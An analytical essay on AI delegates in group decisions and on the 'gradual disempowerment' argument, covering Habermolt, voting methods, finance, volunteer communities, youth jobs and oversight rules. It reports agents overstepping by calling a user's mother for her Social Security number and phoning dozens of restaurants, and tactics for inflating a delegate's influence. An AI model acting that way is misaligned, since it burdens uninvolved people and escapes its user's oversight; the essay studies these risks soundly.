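*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where delegates debate on behalf of real users. The site's name recalls both the Habermas Machine and Moltbook, the message board for agents, but Habermolt's agents represent users and work toward a decision. When Low and colleagues wrote, the site had hosted 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

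A user starts by chatting with her agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it learns about her values in a plain text memory that she can read and edit. The agent takes this memory into every debate. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open debates and, without asking her first, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. She can also send it to a particular debate, in which case it interviews her on that topic before writing anything.

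In each debate, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf. It is instructed to state her position first, avoid hedging and say so if the memory gives no clear answer. The agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement. It then ranks all the proposed statements, and the software combines the rankings to pick a winner.

The user can later edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement her agent proposed, and the software recalculates the result. A debate stays open unless the person who opened it closes it. Once a week, Habermolt emails each user about the recent action by her agent that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

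### Nine delegates and a late proposal

Habermolt counts rankings by the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can also use. Suppose nine tenants' delegates rank three statements about the roof.

| Number of delegates | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | New roof, equal shares | Patch the old one | New roof, top floor pays more |
| 3 | Patch the old one | New roof, top floor pays more | New roof, equal shares |
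| 2 | New roof, top floor pays more | New roof, equal shares | Patch the old one |

The method first compares the statements in pairs. Equal shares beats the patch by 6 to 3, the patch beats the top-floor plan by 7 to 2, and the top-floor plan beats equal shares by 5 to 4. Each statement loses to another, so these comparisons alone don't produce a winner.

The Schulze method therefore compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is that of its weakest victory. Equal shares beats the patch directly with a strength of 6. The patch can reach equal shares only through the top-floor plan, with victories of strength 7 and 5, so that chain has a strength of 5. Equal shares reaches the top-floor plan through the patch with a strength of 6, while the top-floor plan beats equal shares directly with a strength of 5. Equal shares has the stronger chain against both rivals and wins.

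Now a tenth delegate proposes paying for a new roof with a bank loan. The other nine have not ranked this statement, so Habermolt inserts it at the median rank of each delegate's list. The median of three ranks is the second, so this example assumes the software puts the loan second on every list and moves the old second and third statements down one place. It also leaves out the newcomer's own ballot to keep the sums simple.

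The loan now beats equal shares by 5 to 4, because only four delegates ranked equal shares first. It beats the patch by 6 to 3 and the top-floor plan by 7 to 2. It wins outright, although none of the nine delegates has considered it and several may have tenants who refuse to borrow. If the software had put the loan just below the middle statement, it would have lost to all three.

Low and colleagues call the median an unbiased starting position for a new statement, but when there are few statements and no clear favourite, the way the software rounds can decide the result. The problem shrinks as statements accumulate, and when their number is even, the new statement goes exactly in the middle and cannot beat every rival. Agents can also move it when they next run. Until then, anyone who visited the page would see that the building had apparently agreed to borrow. A simple fix would be to stop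 a new statement from winning until most of the delegates have ranked it.

### What Habermolt's users got

Low and colleagues had no direct measure of whether agents that act without consulting their users still express those users' views, so they used a text-comparison model to measure how similar the opinions in each debate were, with 1 meaning no detectable difference. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory.

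Neither a narrow range of models nor a short memory explains the similarity. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Longer memory didn't make opinions more distinctive, and if anything went with slightly more similar ones. Low and colleagues suspect that agents express the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. The comparison is weak, though, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who send an agent to a particular debate probably care more about it and may hold more unusual views.

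The winning statements had a different weakness. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten debates. Two language models judged whether each statement suited the users better than a summary that a single model had written from all the opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on the statement.

| Method | Beat the summary (GPT judge) | Beat the summary (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
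|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements suited the users best but were too vague to act on. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement specific enough to act on has to suit users less well, since naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to reject. The evidence for this trade-off is thin because the judges disagreed so much. The Claude judge rated the specific statements as suiting users almost as well as Habermolt's. No users gave their own verdict on the statements.

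Users could correct their agents, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or may never have checked them.

Some users toned down their agents' claims when they were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Habermolt's ban on hedging may have caused some of these errors. Other users added a point that the agent had left out or asked for simpler language. One user objected to an argument about Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. About half of these exchanges followed an email asking users to review particular actions, so they probably overstate how often people correct an agent unprompted.

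Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it does next. If the agent has already made the same mistake in twenty debates, the user has to find and fix each opinion herself. The software also cannot tell whether she is correcting the agent or has changed her mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking her.

### How much people tell a delegate

Agents may resemble one another because people tell them too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to ask how much it is worth telling a delegate when other people have delegates too. In their model, two people each have a preferred point on a scale, and the AI has a default, which is its guess about people in general. On average,

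delegate's position = λ × person's preference + (1 − λ) × AI's default

Here λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each person wants a decision close to her own preference but also wants to avoid the effort of explaining herself. In the model, a complete explanation takes infinite effort.

Suppose two tenants must agree on the length of the roof's guarantee, and the AI's default is ten years. In the cost function used in the paper's simulations, a tenant's effort is −ln(1 − λ), where λ is how much she reveals about her preference, and her dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the outcome and her preference. If both tenants want thirteen years, each can rely partly on the other's delegate to push for a longer guarantee. At the equilibrium, where neither gains by changing how much she reveals, λ is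 2/3 for each. Both delegates therefore ask for twelve years, and the building gets a guarantee one year shorter than both tenants wanted.

If one tenant wants thirteen years and the other wants seven, each has to counter the other's delegate, and λ rises to 8/9 for both. The delegates ask for about 12.7 and 7.3 years, and the decision is ten, the same as if the tenants had split the difference in person. In this example, the delegates distort the decision only when the tenants agree. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that people with opposed preferences reveal more than equally distant people who are on the same side.

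They also show that the pair's combined dissatisfaction with the decision is never lower with delegates than in person. Delegating can still be worthwhile if attending takes enough effort. When both tenants want thirteen years, it is worthwhile only if the meeting would take each of them more than about 2.1 units of effort, since each would have 1 unit of dissatisfaction with the result and spend 1.1 units briefing the delegate. A person whose preference is close to the AI's default may even do better with delegates, because the other person's delegate drifts towards her preference.

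The theory covers two people and one number, and Chen and colleagues tested it only in simulations. People in the theory can withhold information but cannot exaggerate. It is still a plausible explanation for why delegates end up alike. People who assume that others share their view have little reason to spell it out, so their delegates fill in the same default.

### Votes for people who stay away

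In the extreme case, people tell a delegate nothing. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, and turnout is usually low. In the Swiss town of Aarau, about 12% of eligible people voted (1,703 of 14,310), according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025).

*Generative AI voting* (2024) tested whether AI could vote on people's behalf, using language models to simulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The AI voters represented people more fairly when votes were counted proportionally, as in the method of equal shares, and the benefit was greatest for people likely to abstain. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

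However, a vote estimated from someone's profile is a prediction about her, and she has not authorised anyone to cast it. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* adds that people may have good reasons to abstain and that abstaining can send a powerful message. A tenant who boycotts the roof vote because she thinks the manager has rigged it would not want an AI to raise the turnout by voting on her behalf.

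Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, base the delegate's vote on how the person has voted before. They study groups that vote repeatedly, such as tenants, mostly using rules that favour people who have lost recently. Absences disrupt these rules. Under one of them, every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 in each round, and voters who approved the winning option lose some weight. Absent voters never lose any, so someone who misses five votes returns with a weight of 6, while the group's average is still 1.

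Shah and colleagues simulated 20 voters, a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, choosing among five options in each of 50 rounds. Each delegate learned from its voter's past choices how much she cared about features such as cost. Absence generally made people without delegates wait longer for an outcome they liked and made influence less equal, but with delegates the results stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than half the time. When voters rarely took part, the delegates had too few real votes to learn from.

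The simulation was easier for the delegates than real voting would be, because the simulated voters weighed features in the way the learning method assumes and their underlying preferences never changed. A real tenant may vote for the cheapest option for ten years and then, after a ceiling falls in, care only about safety. A delegate that learned from those ten years would be slow to notice the change. The tenants who come least often might benefit most from a delegate, but they also give it the least to learn from.

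### Delegates in a debate on AI policy

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested delegates on a larger group of real people. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics such as privacy. Each participant tried three processes in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget.

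People most liked taking part directly, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for briefing the single AI. They rated delegates about as fair as direct participation, and the difference was too small for the study to confirm. They generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

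No one in this study deliberated with other people. In the "direct" discussion, each participant talked with four AI agents, and some found it hard to keep up. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants to compare a delegate with a discussion among people. Participants split evenly between the two, but they had tried only the delegate.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, to see what gives a delegate influence. They scored how close the final budget came to each person's preferred budget by halving the sum of the differences and subtracting it from 100. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gave each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

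People got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to ask for specific figures. Exaggerating the figures also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. Four in five human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

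These effects threaten the equality that delegates are supposed to bring. A tenant who knows to tell her delegate "write at length and don't give way" would gain an advantage over her neighbours, and if all forty tenants did this, the discussion would get longer and harder to settle. Software could give every delegate the same number of words, draw the speaking order at random in each round and run all the delegates on one model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but nobody has tested this yet.

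Equal influence would not guarantee a good discussion, however. In an earlier experiment with 1,000 discussions, Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies in words instead of dividing a budget. The agents agreed at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because they needed a task on which the agents would disagree.

### What an absent person misses

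The strongest case for delegates is that the people who attend meetings now may not represent everyone else. If ten of the forty tenants come to meetings, those ten decide for everyone, and they are likely to be the people with free evenings. Delegates could bring in the views of the other thirty, even if imperfectly. But if the ten also send delegates because it is easier, the tenants lose the only real discussion they had.

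That loss matters because deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part, as well as count their views. A ground-floor tenant may arrive convinced that the top floor should pay more, then hear her neighbour describe a child sleeping under the leak and change her mind about what is fair. Her delegate would read the same story, but Habermolt instructs each agent to rank statements by how well they match the values in its user's memory, which the story has not changed.

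A delegate could instead try to predict how she would have responded. The standard set by Jarrett and colleagues seems to require this, since the group should reach the outcome it would have reached with her in the room, where she could have been persuaded. But nobody could check the prediction, because she never heard the story, and she might reasonably object to a delegate deciding on her behalf that she would have changed her mind.

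Critics have raised a milder version of this complaint about mediators. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who notes that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a post on the blog Habermas-Rawls, Habermas said the researchers had misunderstood his theory. These objections apply more strongly to delegates, because people using the machine at least write, read and vote for themselves.

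The little evidence available suggests that people's views still change when they delegate. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people's own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when a delegate took part for them. The difference is reliable but small. It is unclear why the preferences of people who delegated changed. The interview may have made them think, or the result may have persuaded them, and some people probably just give different figures when asked twice. The study also cannot show whether people's reasons improved, or whether they better understood those who disagreed with them.

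### Interviews, reminders and ratification

Interviewing the person about the topic is the most promising way to improve a delegate's brief. Interviews produced more varied opinions on Habermolt, and they give the person a chance to think. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, people who reflected with an AI changed their views more before the discussion than other participants did, but by the end both groups had changed by about the same amount. An interviewer could also give the tenant the best opposing argument and ask for her answer, which would recover a little of what she misses by staying away from the discussion.

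Interviews may also make people trust a delegate more than it deserves. The full title of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) includes the warning that "participation may drive overtrust". The study interviewed people to build agents that could represent them on energy use, and planned to ask each agent and its owner the same survey questions. This is a good test for any delegate. For example, a tenant could answer five questions about the roof, compare her answers with her delegate's and correct any differences before it votes.

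Reminders have worked less well, as only eight of Habermolt's 91 users had revised an opinion. Low and colleagues propose asking users while they are already on the site, and contacting them sooner when an action carries a high risk of misrepresenting them. But the model that estimates this risk compares each action with the agent's memory of the user. If that memory is wrong, an action that matches the mistake is rated low-risk and the user is not alerted.

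Under ratification, the tenants would vote on what the delegates propose. The Habermas Machine already works this way, since it uses predicted votes only to choose drafts for people to judge. With forty delegates, each tenant would make one decision at the end instead of dozens along the way, and would have a reason to read the proposal. Similarly, Claude Code's users objected far more often to whole plans than to single steps.

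A yes-or-no vote on the final plan still leaves out the alternatives. The ballot could show the runner-up, the margin, and how the tenant's own delegate ranked the plans, and let her change that ranking. This would also protect the building from the bank loan that nobody had considered.

Turnout is harder to fix. At Aarau's rate, about five of the forty tenants would vote, and a rule that requires twenty-one personal votes could leave the roof leaking for months. The manager could count delegates' unreviewed votes for choices that are easy to reverse, such as which roofers to invite, and require personal votes for the contract. Either way, she should publish personal votes and unreviewed delegate votes separately. If an option wins 30 to 10 but delegates cast 28 of the 30 votes without their tenants' review, the result is mostly a prediction of what the tenants want.

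## Whether separate losses of human participation add up

The tenants could probably live with any one of these losses. If their agents overpay for the roof, each tenant loses $60, and a tenant whose delegate misread her wishes can vote in person next time. They would be in more trouble if employers, markets and governments all came to need people less at about the same time, because they would have fewer places to turn when something went wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden advance in AI and without any AI system trying to seize power.

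### The argument in six steps

1. Large institutions such as the economy and the state mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting, boycotting and striking. The institutions also have to take people into account because they need people's work, spending and consent.
3. AI that can do most human work reduces that need, and strikes and boycotts lose force as a result.
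4. Competition punishes anyone who holds back. A firm that keeps people checking every decision loses business to faster rivals, and states face similar pressure from other states.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Firms that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and they can no longer reverse the change.

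People might not notice the combined loss for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or government payments while AI makes more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI outcompetes them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to afford necessities in an apparently wealthy economy.

A remedy in one area can also cause a problem in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Citizens then have money to spend, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

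### Which steps evidence can test

There is good evidence that institutions depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60% for over a century. These figures don't show that the economy serves people because it depends on them. As evidence for that link, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from taxpayers, so they can be less responsive to them.

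Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison and add that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people can lose political influence than that they will lose their livelihoods.

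Irwin and colleagues also quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

highest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%, the maximum falls from about 46% of GDP to under 10%. Irwin and colleagues want governments to make up for such losses by taxing the use of AI models. This would help keep a government solvent, but its revenue would no longer depend on how well its citizens could work. It would still depend on their spending, since only final consumers would pay the tax.

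Employment data can show whether AI is reducing the need for workers, and the history of industries that automated early can show whether companies that held back lost out to competitors. The evidence that losses spread from one institution to another consists mainly of examples, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence laws and public attitudes. These examples show that losses can spread, but not how strong the effect usually is.

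The final step is a forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they lose it permanently. On this account, the existential danger begins when people permanently lose the means to revise decisions, not whenever AI takes over a task. For example, a tenant whose agent votes for her has lost little if she can still dismiss it.

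### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios mostly watch, but in history they have often fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread uniformly. The European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently, so even if people lose influence in one place, they may keep it in another.

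People also act on what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A warning about disempowerment could have the opposite effect by mobilising people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in which society reacts to an AI breakthrough before it arrives.

The critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss whether institutions could keep one another in check. They argue that such checks can backfire, and that governments with AI-run security forces could put down a revolt. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a gradual loss of influence could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

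The disagreement is largely about which feedback is stronger. Let L be the share of their influence that people have lost, in percentage points. A very simple model is

next year's L = L + a + (b − c) × L

where *a* is the steady pressure of automation, *b* is how much past losses speed up new ones, and *c* is how much they provoke resistance. Suppose *a* is 2 points a year. Without any feedback, people lose all their influence in 50 years. If *b* is 0.1 and nobody resists, it takes 19 years. If *c* is 0.2 and *b* is still 0.1, the loss levels off at 20 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *b* or *c*, but modest differences between them separate a stable loss from a total one.

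Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have answered Jedlička directly. An earlier essay by Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, answers the related objection that other institutions will compensate when one stops serving people. States can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but if all of them need people less, each institution that compensates for another comes under more strain while weakening for the same reason.

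This reasoning applies to resistance too. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios needed scripts from them. Writers whom a studio had already replaced would have no leverage in a strike. In the model, *c* would shrink as L grew, so people would have to resist while they still had something to withhold. Jedlička's examples are encouraging because they show that people resist early, but they don't show that late resistance would work.

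*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions already serve people well enough for corrections to work. If institutions don't, people have less to lose than the argument suggests, but also fewer ways to stop the loss.

A more hopeful objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask where a policy was leading and get a warning in time. But firms and governments deploy much of the AI, and the advisers they deploy work for them. Kulveit and colleagues list faithful personal delegates among the possible remedies, though the Habermolt delegates, whose opinions closely resembled one another, did not yet meet that standard.

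### Trading floors and the flash crash

Human participation can fall because machines replace people who wanted to continue or because people leave by choice. It can also appear to fall when people move into a different role. Finance, which automated long before language models, has the longest record of these changes.

Until the 1980s, traders on many exchanges bought and sold by shouting and signalling on a trading floor. London's stock exchange moved to screens and telephones in 1986. Exchanges that kept their floors risked losing business. In 1997, London's futures exchange, LIFFE, handled most of the trade in German government bond futures, but by the end of 1998 nearly all of it had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt.

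The New York Stock Exchange kept its trading floor but automated most trades. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a small order there took an average of 10.1 seconds to complete in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over that period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1% to 25.1%, as faster rivals took the rest. This is good evidence that slower exchanges can lose business to faster ones, at least where customers can easily switch.

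People still write the trading programs, set limits on their losses, supervise them and negotiate very large trades. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, they also help run the opening and closing auctions. The exchange closed its floor in March 2020 because of Covid-19. *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, used the closure to measure what the traders who still worked there contributed, and found that trading costs, volatility and pricing errors all rose without them.

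The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed the limits of that supervision. US share indices that were already down for the day fell by another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The market regulators reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

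Volume was a poor guide to how many contracts the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange broke the cycle. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the firm using it had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of that size. US prosecutors later also blamed a London trader, who pleaded guilty to placing fake orders, so the program was probably not the only cause.

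No supervisor could have understood those 14 seconds in time to act, but people's decisions mattered before and after. Someone had chosen the 9% rule without a price limit, and after the market closed, exchanges and regulators cancelled trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent. Regulators then extended the use of automatic trading halts, the kind of corrective feedback Jedlička expects.

Most floor brokers lost that job, but finding out what became of them would require career records, not just the total number of jobs on the floor. If former brokers moved to electronic trading desks at similar pay, their role changed. If they left the industry after searching for work in it, the machines replaced them. If they retired early on good terms, many of them may have been glad to go.

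### Volunteers who can no longer keep up

Volunteers have no wages to lose, so they can leave whenever the work stops being worthwhile. One group reconstructs the source code of old video games through matching decompilation, which means writing code until it compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. This used to take years for many games. Luke Street, a developer known online as "encounter", set up the website decomp.dev in 2024 to track these projects and give each one a progress score.

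In October 2026, Street closed the site's public index and leaderboard. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* (2026) reports that existing projects can still update their pages, but new ones cannot join. Street announced no date for a full shutdown.

GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* (2026) quotes Street's statement that AI can speed up the work "in a significant way" with guidance and review. But Street objected to people who copied others' unfinished projects, "finished" them with AI, gave little back and raced to release rough PC versions. Progress scores had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took effort, but had since become "a hollow numbers game".

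Street also declined to police the results because, according to the statement in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), poor AI work is hard to define and a single hobbyist lacks the energy to judge hundreds of projects.

Street chose to withdraw, though under pressure. It is less clear what happened to the other volunteers. Some use AI themselves, and the attention also brought in newcomers who wanted to learn. The progress scores don't show whether people were replaced or left for other reasons, because the scores rise whether people or models do the work. The histories Street kept online might help. If experienced contributors stopped mainly on games that an AI copy had overtaken, replacement is the likely explanation. If they also left games that nobody had copied, they may have lost interest in the community, but only asking them would confirm it. Contributors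 who now mostly review code have changed roles.

More games will probably have readable source code sooner, which benefits anyone who wants to study them. But many volunteers enjoyed solving the puzzle together, and measuring only output would leave out the loss of that experience.

The scientific archive arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal peer review, instead relies on volunteer moderators. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, also reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI has loosened the practical limit on how fast authors can write.

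arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October, as a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers count towards the limit because someone had to read them.

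Submissions kept rising despite the cap, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap affects only people who would have uploaded more than two papers a month, and a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so a team of five can still post ten a month. The October total also doesn't show whether the cap helped moderators, whose work may have become easier if the cap removed the worst papers and kept out the most prolific senders.

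Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Someone who works with AI and automated laboratories may get results in days, while people still choose the questions. The submission cap does protect moderators' role by restricting that of researchers. A researcher with three good papers has to wait or ask a co-author to upload one.

arXiv's moderators have not been replaced, and the cap is an attempt to keep their job manageable. To find out whether it works, arXiv could publish how many moderators are active, how many hours they spend, how long papers wait and why moderators resign. If software began to reject most papers and the moderators heard only appeals, the number of volunteers might stay the same while their role shrank.

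### Young workers in three countries

Jobs are the most direct test of whether institutions need people less. Three 2026 studies looked at young workers, who are often the first affected when hiring falls. They are *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen; the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026); and a Statistics Canada study reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

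| Country | What happened to young people | What counts against large-scale replacement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers | The researchers found no widespread displacement |
| France | Since late 2022, permanent hiring fell more in AI-exposed occupations | Total headcount did not discernibly fall |
| Canada | Youth hiring fell | It also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI |

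These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. In France, if permanent hiring falls but headcount does not, either fewer people are leaving or employers are filling posts in other ways. Beginners can be shut out while everyone already employed stays. The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, because if hiring also falls where AI can do little, something else, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the decline.

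Irwin and colleagues cite an earlier Stanford paper as showing a 16% rise in unemployment in exposed entry-level jobs, but that paper measured a relative fall in employment. Someone missing from those jobs may be unemployed, studying or working elsewhere.

Data on vacancies and applications could distinguish between the explanations. If AI is replacing beginners, employers will advertise fewer posts and get more applicants for each. If young people are avoiding careers they expect AI to take over, applications will fall and employers will have trouble filling posts. If the jobs have changed, headcount will hold steady while the advertised duties shift, perhaps from drafting reports to checking them.

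Withdrawal by choice can also turn into replacement. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless. Fewer people then learn those skills, so employers have more reason to automate the work. AI can end up replacing people even where it would not otherwise have been good enough to do so. Fewer people would also be able to check the agents' work, which is the shortage of experienced operators that Bainbridge feared.

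### People as sensors and signatories

Agents may still call on people often, but for small tasks. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Umang Bhatt warns that people will be "less in the loop and more on call". Agents cannot see or touch the world, so they ask someone who can. For example, an insurer's agent might need photographs of a dented car. A company called RentAHuman already lets agents book people to photograph a building or report on the food at a restaurant.

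Bhatt compares two clinicians. One signs off on a treatment plan and so exercises authority, while the other checks for a fever at an agent's request and only supplies a reading. Both would count as human involvement in a log of the agent's actions. People can also become signatories, who confirm a decision and take the blame for it. When an agent ranks job candidates and a manager approves its first choice, the manager may have to answer a discrimination claim about the agent's ranking.

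The burden can fall on people who never agreed to it. In one of Bhatt's examples, an agent needs its user's Social Security number while she is in a meeting. It knows that her mother has the number and answers the phone, so it calls her mother. The people who respond fastest get the most requests, which Bhatt calls a tax on responsiveness. One user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and each employee who picked up spent time answering a stranger's questions.

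In the roof project, the agents would probably keep asking the tenant under the leak for photographs. If each of the forty delegates asks her once a week and each request takes three minutes, she spends two hours a week on them. Bhatt proposes that agents log whom they asked, what they asked and how they used the answer, and that each agent have an hourly limit on its questions. The log would help, but the limit would not do much for this tenant, because forty agents that each obey it can still overwhelm her. She needs a limit on the total number of requests she receives, and the agents need to share her answers.

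Much of this is a change of role, which isn't always for the worse. Taking a photograph can be useful work, and it may be all the involvement a busy person wants. The essay gives cases and an argument but no figures on how common the pattern is. Bhatt's logs could provide those figures if they also recorded what people were able to decide. A person who can refuse a request, ask what it is for and change the agent's plan still has a say. If the logs contain many requests to the same people and almost no plans changed by their answers, those people are working as sensors. If people stop replying, they have withdrawn, and if agents start sending robots or cameras in their place, the agents have replaced them.

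### Looking for links between the losses

Cheap, fast automated work has affected traders, game enthusiasts, moderators and young workers. Kulveit and colleagues claim more than a shared cause, because their argument also requires the loss in one area to worsen the loss in another. None of these cases shows that happening. Falling youth employment did not lead Street to close an index, and decompilers had no effect on arXiv.

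One loss of participation could plausibly lead to another. A young person who earns less can afford only a weaker agent, and in Project Deal the weaker agents got worse prices for their owners, who mostly didn't notice. Someone short of time and money is also more likely to accept small paid errands from other people's agents. Researchers could test for such links by following the same people for several years to see whether losing income predicts worse deals and less political participation, after allowing for the well-known effects of poverty itself.

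Separate losses may also be linked through people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines cases where using a language model gives people a distorted view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not authentically theirs. It stresses that deferring to an AI is not a loss in itself. But if teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects human values and still outcompete people working alone, the market will spread those distortions to important work.

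The differences that Jedlička points to could provide a test at the scale of whole countries. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become less responsive to voters where labour's share of income falls furthest, and places that restrict AI should lose business to places that don't. If Jedlička is right, the sharpest losses should provoke strikes, new laws and changes of government that slow the trend. These comparisons need figures from before the change, so somebody would need to start collecting them while people still make most of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount those systems spend without supervision.

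## Laws and institutional rules that preserve a human role

While people still make most decisions, they can write rules that reserve some of them for humans. A rule can give a person notice, a veto, the final decision, an appeal, a part in the deliberation or time to respond. Lawmakers often call all of these "human oversight", but a tenant who can appeal against her share of the cost of a roof has much less influence than one who helped decide how to divide that cost.

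| What the person gets | Who must do what | How to check it | How it fails with many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The deployer tells people what agents will decide and for whom | Ask some of them beforehand what they know | Every agent sends its own notice and nobody reads them |
| Veto | Software blocks an action that the person refuses | Refuse a test action and see if it stops | Other agents reach the same result another way |
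| Final decision | A named person decides, with the power to choose differently | Plant errors and count how many she corrects | Agents have already dropped the alternatives |
| Appeal | The deployer appoints someone who can reverse the result | Count appeals, delays and reversals | Other deals already depend on the result |
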